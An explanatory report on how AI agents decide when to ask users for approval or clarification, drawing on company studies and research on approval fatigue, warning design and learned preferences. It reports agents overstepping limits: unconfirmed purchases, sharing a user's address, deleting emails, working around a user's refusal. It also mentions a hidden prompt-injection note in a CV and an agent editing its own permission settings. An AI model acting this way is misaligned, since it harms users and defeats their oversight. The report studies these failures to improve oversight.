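The companies differ in who makes the decision. Meta requires the user to approve every purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. OpenAI lets people who use dots decide in advance what a dot may do alone, and adds a separate check before the dot acts. In an example from OpenAI's announcement *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on 2 December, a dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Another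 user's dot might have different permissions. Anthropic has the second model make most decisions in Claude Code.

All the rules in the table depend on the type of action or on what the user has authorised, not on whether an answer would be worth the interruption. This is probably because users can understand such rules and developers can check them.

Some of the wording is vague. OpenAI said ChatGPT agent would ask before taking actions with "real-world consequences", and PC Gamer wondered how narrowly OpenAI defines that phrase. It clearly covers making a purchase, but it might not cover planning an evening out that goes badly.

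The table doesn't cover clarifying questions, and the stated rules for those are even vaguer. On its help page for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says only that the agent will pause "for clarification or confirmation when needed". As a security precaution, OpenAI also advises users to avoid open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." Users who make such requests anyway can't tell from this guidance which missing details the agent will ask about and which it will guess.

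Sheasha acknowledges that Muse will still make mistakes. As one safeguard, Meta passes everything Muse does outside its own machine through a separate program called Sentinel, which Muse can't override. Such a check would still work if the agent lost an instruction, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox. However, Sentinel can let an action through without asking the user.

### When Claude Code stopped

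The most useful source on observed behaviour is an analysis Anthropic published in February 2026. In 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

To find out why, Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The table gives the most common causes.

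| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
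| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Vague requests account for only about one stop in eight. In a third of stops, Claude needed test results, credentials or other things it presumably couldn't get by itself. Clearer requests would do little to prevent those stops. Giving the agent more access might prevent them, but it would also make mistakes riskier.

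Choices between approaches are the largest group and the hardest to judge. The user may well need to make the choice between two paid services, but many users would let Claude choose between two equivalent libraries. The 11% figure for approval requests probably excludes most of Claude Code's built-in permission prompts, because these don't end a turn under Anthropic's definition.

Most of these stops probably caused little delay, because the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and the user had often only just sent the request. By early January, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes, so overnight runs were very unusual.

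We can't tell from the data whether the questions were needed. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. Complex tasks also tend to leave more details unspecified, so an agent that asks twice as often on them could still be asking too little.

The data don't include questions that Claude should have asked but didn't. Such omissions may have caused some of the 32% of interruptions in which users supplied context or corrections, but in others users will have been correcting ordinary mistakes. Telling these apart would require examining individual sessions, which Anthropic couldn't do for privacy reasons. It relied on Claude's own classifications instead.

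Nearly all of the sessions involved software. They also date from late 2025 and early 2026, when users had to approve each action by default. Auto mode now handles most approvals, so the mix of reasons may be quite different.

Anthropic found a different pattern among agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, complex tasks depend more on the agent's own judgment about when to stop.

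### When products act without the user

AARP says OpenAI's Operator went "rogue" when it spent $31 on a dozen eggs, an incident Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler described in February 2025. Operator was supposed to confirm purchases first, but in OpenAI's own tests it sometimes failed to ask.

A more complicated case arose in September 2026. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Matt Robb had used Meta's Muse agent to handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. According to screenshots Robb posted, Muse negotiated a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't realise anyone had been invited over. Meta began an investigation, and when Sood wrote, it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorisation it already had.

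If Muse had no permission to share the address, it broke a rule. If Robb had given it general permission to deal with buyers, it may have followed every rule and still done something Robb would have wanted to know about. The second possibility would be harder to fix. It resembles the errors of Claude Code's automated check, which interpreted instructions such as "Clean up the PR" too broadly. Rules about buying, sending and deleting also don't obviously cover telling a stranger where someone lives.

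Neither incident shows how often such things happen. People are much more likely to post about an agent that invites a stranger to their home than about one that asks first.

### The missing test

No source described here independently tests whether the main products, on their default settings, ask when they should. Staufer and colleagues compared documentation, Decodo scored documentation and tested only selected claims, and Anthropic and OpenAI studied their own systems. Scale Labs' rerun of HiL-Bench with commercial coding agents comes closest, but it tests whether agents ask for missing information in programming and database work, not whether they ask for approval before making purchases or sending messages.

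Feng and colleagues propose a method that could serve as a starting point, which they call assisted evaluation:

1. The agent attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches the threshold.
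4. The evaluators assign the agent a level based on how much involvement it needed.

This measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, not whether it asks for help at the right time. With a threshold of 90%, an agent could reach level 5 even if it made one purchase in ten wrongly and without approval.

A better test would give each product the same test email account, shop, files and payment card. Some requests would already authorise the action, some would omit a detail only the user knows, and some would omit a detail the agent could find in the files. Evaluators would count the consequential actions each product took without permission, the necessary questions it failed to ask, and the pauses that did not change the outcome. They would need to report all three counts together to avoid rewarding constant asking. They would also need to repeat the test whenever a company changed its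 defaults, as Anthropic did in August.

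## Whether users' approvals are informed

Most of these products still rely on the user to approve some risky actions, so approval fatigue can undo the protection they offer. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that measured how often people stop a dangerous command when an agent asks to run it.

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

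Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. In this test, having a person review actions after the check would have added very little.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command even early on. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

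The testers also had none of their own files at risk. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews laboratory studies of browser warnings in which having little at risk affected what participants did. In one, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's website, compared with 36% of those logging in with their own details. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through. Developers protecting their own code would therefore probably block more than 13.6%. But even if they blocked three times as many, they would catch less than half of what the check caught.

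Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement reports how many dangerous commands each side blocked, but not how many harmless ones, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The commands were also dangerous whatever the user wanted, which suits an automated check. The experiment didn't test other mistakes that confirmation is meant to catch, such as a harmless-looking email to the wrong client. As Willison pointed out, the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

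People are much better at spotting dangerous commands when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About a third of the commands were threats. The average player missed one threat in three, though players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands. The players chose a game about spotting threats, so they aren't typical users, but the result suggests that many of Anthropic's testers could have understood the command but didn't look at it.

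### Why users approve commands and reject plans

In real use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes. Anthropic acknowledges that most permission prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Someone who read every word might still approve nearly all of the prompts.

The difference from plans probably has several causes. A plan usually comes before the work starts and describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. Rejecting it may take only a sentence of correction. A permission prompt interrupts work the user has already agreed to, and refusing may stall that work. Many users who reject a plan presumably just want a different one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users caught something dangerous.

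Commands are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and attributed the problem in 31 of them to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. In the browser game, the threat that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% approved. The agent's log, just above the prompt, showed that the script sent data to an outside server.

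People who are generally careful still often approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review, perhaps because they had something concrete to check.

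According to Anthropic, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Asking about every action can therefore lead users to disable the prompts entirely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so they don't show that the user trusts the agent.

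### Older research on warnings

People respond less to a signal the more it repeats, which psychologists call habituation. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues studied it with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments in *Tuning out security warnings* (2018). Over three weeks, users became substantially less likely to heed permission warnings. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, the decline was much slower and most users still heeded them at the end.

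Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports that people who are used to ordinary notifications pay less attention to security warnings, even if they can consciously tell the two apart. Making the warnings look different, or requiring a different response to them, reduces this effect. A request to delete a database therefore shouldn't look like the fifty requests to run tests that came before it. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command appeared in an ordinary permission prompt, where habituation is likely to do the most harm.

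Warnings can still work. Akhawe and Felt recorded more than 25 million browser warnings in normal use. Depending on the browser and the threat, users clicked through 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They clicked through 33% of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections and 70% of Chrome's. Repetition may explain part of this difference, because Firefox stopped warning users about a site once they had accepted it, while Chrome warned them again on every visit.

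The warnings that people heeded most were almost always accurate. Agents' permission prompts, by contrast, nearly always concern something harmless, so users learn that they can ignore them.

### Experiments that change the request

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better approval requests lead to better decisions. In one of its examples, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name doesn't reveal the raw rows, so a user who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

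Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four versions of the request.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
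| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice case, the user of the last version read that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and had to judge whether that was allowed. Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The further gain from organising the facts was ten decisions out of 120, which could be due to chance.

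People may do worse outside the experiment, where unsafe requests are much rarer. Participants also saw only correct statements, but in a separate test, the software that produces these statements missed 13 of 120 violations. A real user would therefore sometimes see a clear, reassuring statement that left out the problem.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, varied the warning instead. They had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had manipulated, for example through a hidden note in a job applicant's CV. Only 8.6% of people noticed anything wrong after a single warning at the start. The share was 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25% with an alert that interrupted people when the agent produced something suspicious. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so these figures are approximate.

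The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. It raised detection from 6% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 8% to 15% for travel options. Some people who missed the attack said the warnings had made them feel safer.

People also look harder when something has visibly gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily identified faulty code when a check failed, but often missed faults in code that passed the checks, while remaining highly confident.

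### What a request should say

An informative confirmation request tells the user five things:

- The exact action. "Run the setup script" isn't enough if the user can't see what the script does.
- Its target and effects, such as which files it will delete, who will receive the message, and where the attached data came from.
- Whether the user can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing this, so that users don't treat every action of the same type as equally risky.
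- Why the agent needs to do it, preferably in the user's own words. An agent's own argument might talk the user into a mistake.
- The alternatives, including a less drastic one. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people were frustrated that agents chose among several valid options without consulting them, even though OpenAI's Operator asked before placing an order.

Hossain and colleagues tested the first two, along with a reminder of the user's original instructions. The case for the rest depends on reasoning and on what users say they want. A request also has to be short. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) reports a study of 31 people using two commercial agents, in which one of the main problems was that the agents communicated too much.

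A request can contain all this information and still mislead. An agent that calls a deletion "tidying up" understates the risk and removes the cue that might have made the user stop. In the browser game, players missed 35% of the commands that would have accessed things outside the task, such as a file of cloud passwords. That was about three times their miss rate for commands that looked destructive. Bundling several actions into one request has a similar effect, because the user may approve the dangerous one to get the others done.

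Requests designed to steer users toward approval get more approvals but lead to worse decisions. *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2019) found that people shown a highlighted button for accepting all cookies agreed to more uses of their data. They were also less able to recall what they had chosen, and regretted it more often. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010), an experiment with 80,000 users of a privacy tool, found that people agreed less often when the buttons made clear that the choice was voluntary. Developers who judge requests by their approval rate will therefore tend to choose the less honest version.

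An agent also shouldn't treat approval for one action as approval for another. If the user agrees to let it send a file and the agent then changes the file, it needs to ask again. Hossain and colleagues designed a system that enforces this by tying each approval to the exact details the user saw. Nor should an agent work around a refusal. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

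Suppose the agent in the "cancel my job" incident had asked for confirmation like this:

> To finish the cleanup you approved, I need to stop a stale job and tidy up its files. Continue? [**Yes, recommended**] [No]

The user can't tell which job it means or that "tidy up" means "delete". The request combines two actions, relies on an approval the user never gave for either, and steers them towards "yes". A better request would be:

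> Cancel the job eval-2? You wrote "cancel my job", and you have two running: eval-2, which has run for 31 hours, and eval-3, which started today. Cancelling eval-2 would permanently lose those 31 hours of work. Suspending it would keep them. [Cancel eval-2] [Suspend eval-2] [Cancel eval-3] [Do nothing]

This version leaves the files alone, and the agent would ask separately if it needed to delete them. It also lets a user who meant eval-3 correct the agent without having to remember the job's name.

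### Asking less often, and better

Defenders of confirmation reply that Anthropic's experiment tested a bad way of asking. They say nobody reads dozens of similar prompts about technical commands, so software should handle those and leave the user a few clear requests about matters such as payments and messages. The rejection rate for plans and the success of some browser warnings suggest that people can give such requests their attention.

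Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to prompt users frequently or to review actions automatically with little transparency or user control. Better timing may make confirmation less of a burden. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming at intermediate points instead of only at the end cut task time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it.

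But asking less often may not make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount.

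One group had to decide whether to approve each of the 18 actions, and approved 40% of the seven that overreached. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model had referred to them, and approved 46% of the same seven. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They mostly chose "ask", saw about 11 prompts each, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

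The third figure exaggerates the difference, because people who strongly objected to an action could ban it in advance and never see the prompt. Even counting those bans, the third group blocked only 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that had to approve everything. Yan also added some participants to the third group without random assignment.

Some of the approvals may have been sensible. In every group, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind. Of the people asked about every action, only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average, which may be too short for fatigue to build up. The experiment therefore doesn't show what fewer prompts would do over weeks of use.

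The evidence is therefore stronger for improving requests than for merely reducing their number. But good requests take longer to read, so reducing the number helps make time for them. At the speeds that Hossain and colleagues measured, someone who gets 50 requests a day would spend about 14 minutes reading short descriptions or 28 minutes reading the most informative ones. If software settled 45 of the 50, the most informative descriptions of the other five would take less than three minutes to read. Hossain and colleagues suggest that software send people the cases it lacks the evidence to decide and state what evidence is missing. Users should also get the decisions that depend on what they want, because no check can settle those by inspecting a command.

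## Asking different users more or less often

Some people want their agent to ask more questions than it does. In *Feature request for a way to tune how prone an agent*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes reading an agent's reasoning and finding that it had guessed when it was unsure. The user often adds "I love questions" to prompts, but expects that other people would like a setting that reduces questions. An agent could adapt to these preferences, and could also ask a user less often once it has done well with them.

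### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's February 2026 study compared Claude Code users by experience. Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

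The figures fit two explanations. Users may stop approving each action and instead watch the work, ready to step in when something looks wrong. Or they may become less careful, and interrupt more because Claude gets further into trouble before they notice.

They also fit more ordinary explanations. A user who approves every action can stop Claude by refusing a request, but a user who has turned the requests off has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise with auto-approval even if both users stopped Claude equally often. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Anthropic's auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been different from the start.

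Researchers could separate these explanations by following the same people over time and recording which harmful actions they stopped, and how soon. People who have moved from approving to watching should stop at least as many harmful actions as they did when they were new, and usually early, while people who have become careless should miss more and interrupt mainly once the damage is obvious. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) offers useful measures, including how often each person steps in, how much of the work they then do themselves, and whether they hand control back. Someone watching closely would probably step in briefly and let the agent continue.

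A new study would also have to account for auto mode. It is now the default on most plans, so a high rate of automatic approval no longer shows that a user chose that setting.

### Settings, prices and limits

The simplest way to adapt is to let users choose how often the agent asks. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for scientific computing with three settings. Under "assist", the agent only makes suggestions. Under "approve", the default, it works freely in the user's project folders but asks before changing files elsewhere or submitting a workflow. Under "autopilot", it never asks. The "approve" setting makes the agent ask about files elsewhere partly because they include its own configuration, which it could edit to change its permissions.

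A setting like this controls which actions need approval, but not which clarifying questions are worth asking. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma 2 9B, to take the penalty for asking a question as a number in its instructions. Its reward was the accuracy of the answer on a 100-point scale, minus that penalty for each question and a separate penalty for each word of the answer. On a set of factual questions, the trained model asked for clarification 55% of the time when there was no penalty for asking and 18% when the penalty was 20 points. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties it hadn't seen in training. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the same numbers but no such training, asked more as the penalty rose. Berant and colleagues left open how to work out the right penalty for a user from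 their behaviour.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed limits on the number of questions, using eight models and simulated customers. Each question counted as one to three units of burden, with more for questions that were hard to read or unnecessary. A limit of three questions per task cut the burden by 36% and the task score by 2.8 points out of 100. A limit of one cut the burden by 73% and the score by 7.1 points. Telling the models to ask sparingly cut the burden by only 16%.

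These results give a rough way to match a limit to a user. Someone who would give up more than about two points of task score to avoid one unit of burden is better off with the three-question limit than with no limit. The best limit also depends on the agent. When each unit of burden counted as a loss of three points, GPT-6 Astra did best with a limit of two or three questions, while most of the models did best with a limit of one. Learning a limit for each user remains future work here too.

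### Rewarding agents for following preferences

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, made users' preferences part of the reward. Their simulated users had 20 preferences about questions, such as having none at all, having them only at the start, or getting them as multiple choice. The researchers kept eight of the preferences out of training to test whether the agent could follow new ones. The reward adds three parts:

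- **Task success** earns up to 1.
- **Good questions** earn 0.05 if all of them are easy to answer. Each question the user can't answer loses 0.1, and each one that would require extra work from the user loses 0.5.
- **Fit with the user's preference** earns 0.05, and violations carry a penalty that depends on the preference.

For a user who wants no questions, the agent's penalty for asking is 1, equal to the most it can score for completing the task. A question that turned failure into success would therefore score no higher than failing without asking. This penalty may suit someone fixing a small bug, but an agent about to overwrite the wrong database should ask anyway.

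The table shows results on vague requests to find the code responsible for a software problem. All scores are out of 100, and the last column covers only sessions in which the agent asked a question.

| Model | Task score | Low effort for the user | Followed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 |
| Trained with all three rewards | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 |
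| Trained without the preference reward | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 |
| Trained on task success alone | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 |

Training on task success alone improved the task score as much as training with all three rewards, but the model then followed preferences less often than before. With all three rewards, the model also learned to ask about every vague request, while still asking about few of the precise ones.

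The researchers then had 33 people with programming experience use the agents on 100 software issues. The participants gave the trained model an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5, which solved more of the issues. The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants judged the number about right in 79%. They said it followed their preferences in 68%, and some complained about generic or repeated questions. This is good evidence that a model can learn to follow different stated preferences about questions, but the model didn't have to work those preferences out from experience.

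### Learning from how users react

Few people tell an agent how often they want to hear from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether agents can learn this from users' reactions. They based four simulated users on television characters and gave each one preferences about 14 aspects of an assistant's behaviour, including how much it does without asking. The preferences could differ between work and personal life. Across 99 sessions, the users revealed their preferences only by reacting to what the agent did.

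Agents with no memory of those sessions chose the right behaviour 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. Three memory systems that search past conversations did no better, because they usually retrieved what the user had been working on rather than how the user had wanted to be treated. Agents that kept a file of notes chose correctly 59.2% of the time. When the researchers told the agents the preference, they chose correctly almost every time.

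The notes didn't help agents keep work and personal preferences apart. In 27% of cases where the two differed, agents with notes applied one preference to both. This mistake could matter a lot, because a user who is happy for an agent to act alone at work may still want to approve a message to their family. For now, a setting the user can see is more reliable than a preference the agent has inferred.

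An agent may need to ask questions to learn about a user. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) trains web agents to ask about preferences that may help with later tasks. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking, the agent asked 1.79 times as many questions, and the questions' net benefit fell once their burden was subtracted.

An agent could also predict what a user would permit. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) makes such predictions from the user's past decisions and suggests asking when a prediction is uncertain. It also finds that people grant fewer permissions after an agent makes a mistake.

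### Ten good edits

Suppose an agent has asked before each of ten file edits, and the user has approved all ten unchanged. Interrupting the user to ask does 1 unit of harm, a bad edit does 5 because the user can undo it, and a bad deletion does 500. Assume for now that the user always catches a bad action when asked.

Before it has any record, the agent estimates a 25% chance that an action will be bad. It gives that estimate the weight of four earlier actions, one of them bad, so after ten good edits it puts the chance of a bad edit at one in 14, or about 7%.

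| Next action | Chance it is bad | Expected harm without asking | Should the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edit | 25% | 1.25 | Yes |
| Edit after ten good edits | 7% | 0.36 | No |
| Deletion after ten good edits | 25% | 125 | Yes |

The edits aren't evidence about deletions, so the estimate for deletions stays at 25%. Even if the agent wrongly used 7%, the expected harm would be 36, and it should still ask. It could stop asking only when its estimate fell below one in 500, which would take nearly 500 good deletions, or almost five years for someone who deletes files twice a week.

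Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends this separation, with one record for each type of action. The record should include refusals, corrections and what happened afterwards. If a user corrects the date range in every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100% even though the agent was wrong every time. Jarmak cites a proposal to give an agent more freedom once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure.

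*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes rules for moving an agent between levels of freedom. An agent gains freedom in one skill when its correction rate is low and has fallen over the last three review periods, and only if a person authorises the change. It loses that freedom automatically if its work gets worse. Taken literally, the first rule would stop an agent that never needed correction from advancing, because its correction rate couldn't fall. Requiring authorisation is more useful. In the example, the agent could point out that the user had approved ten edits unchanged and offer to stop asking about edits in that folder. The paper's small pilot measured the quality of an agent's output, so it doesn't show whether the rules make agents safer.

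### When a good record misleads

The example assumed a careful user, but quick approvals may come from approval fatigue. Say one agent makes bad edits 5% of the time and another makes them 25% of the time. If the user catches every bad edit, ten approvals in a row are about 11 times as likely with the better agent. If the user catches only 13.6%, the rate at which testers blocked dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, ten approvals in a row are only 1.3 times as likely with the better agent, so they are almost no evidence of an agent's quality. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend monitoring whether reviewers are still paying attention and occasionally testing them with planted cases.

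Novices may approve everything an agent does because they can't judge it, so the agent can have a perfect approval record with the users least able to check its work. Novices also need different questions. An agent can ask a programmer whether a shop's website should cache its prices, but it should ask someone with no technical background whether slow pages would be worse than occasionally outdated prices. Experience with an agent isn't the same as expertise, since a person can run 750 Claude Code sessions without learning much about databases.

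An agent's record on easy tasks can be a poor guide to how it will handle harder ones, even within one type of action. Correcting a spelling mistake and rewriting the code that charges customers are both file edits. Summer Yue's agent behaved well for weeks on a small inbox before it deleted emails from a large one.

Records also go out of date. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists changes that may invalidate an earlier permission, including a new model, a new tool, or a move from testing software to releasing it. If the developer replaces the model every few months, an agent may never complete 500 deletions on the same one.

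One user's record will almost always be too short to show how often an agent causes rare disasters. Jarmak concludes that for some actions, a user's record can't justify giving the agent more freedom, even if every such action so far has gone well, and that people should always approve the most dangerous ones. A company could pool records from thousands of users to get a much better estimate of how often its agent makes a serious mistake. But the pooled record wouldn't show whether a particular user wanted particular files deleted.

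Zhang and Zhang propose giving an agent more freedom as it performs well, but only up to a ceiling the user has set in advance. A separate program enforces the ceiling, and only the user can raise it. If Yue had set the ceiling at archiving, the agent could have earned the right to archive without asking, but not to delete, however well it performed.
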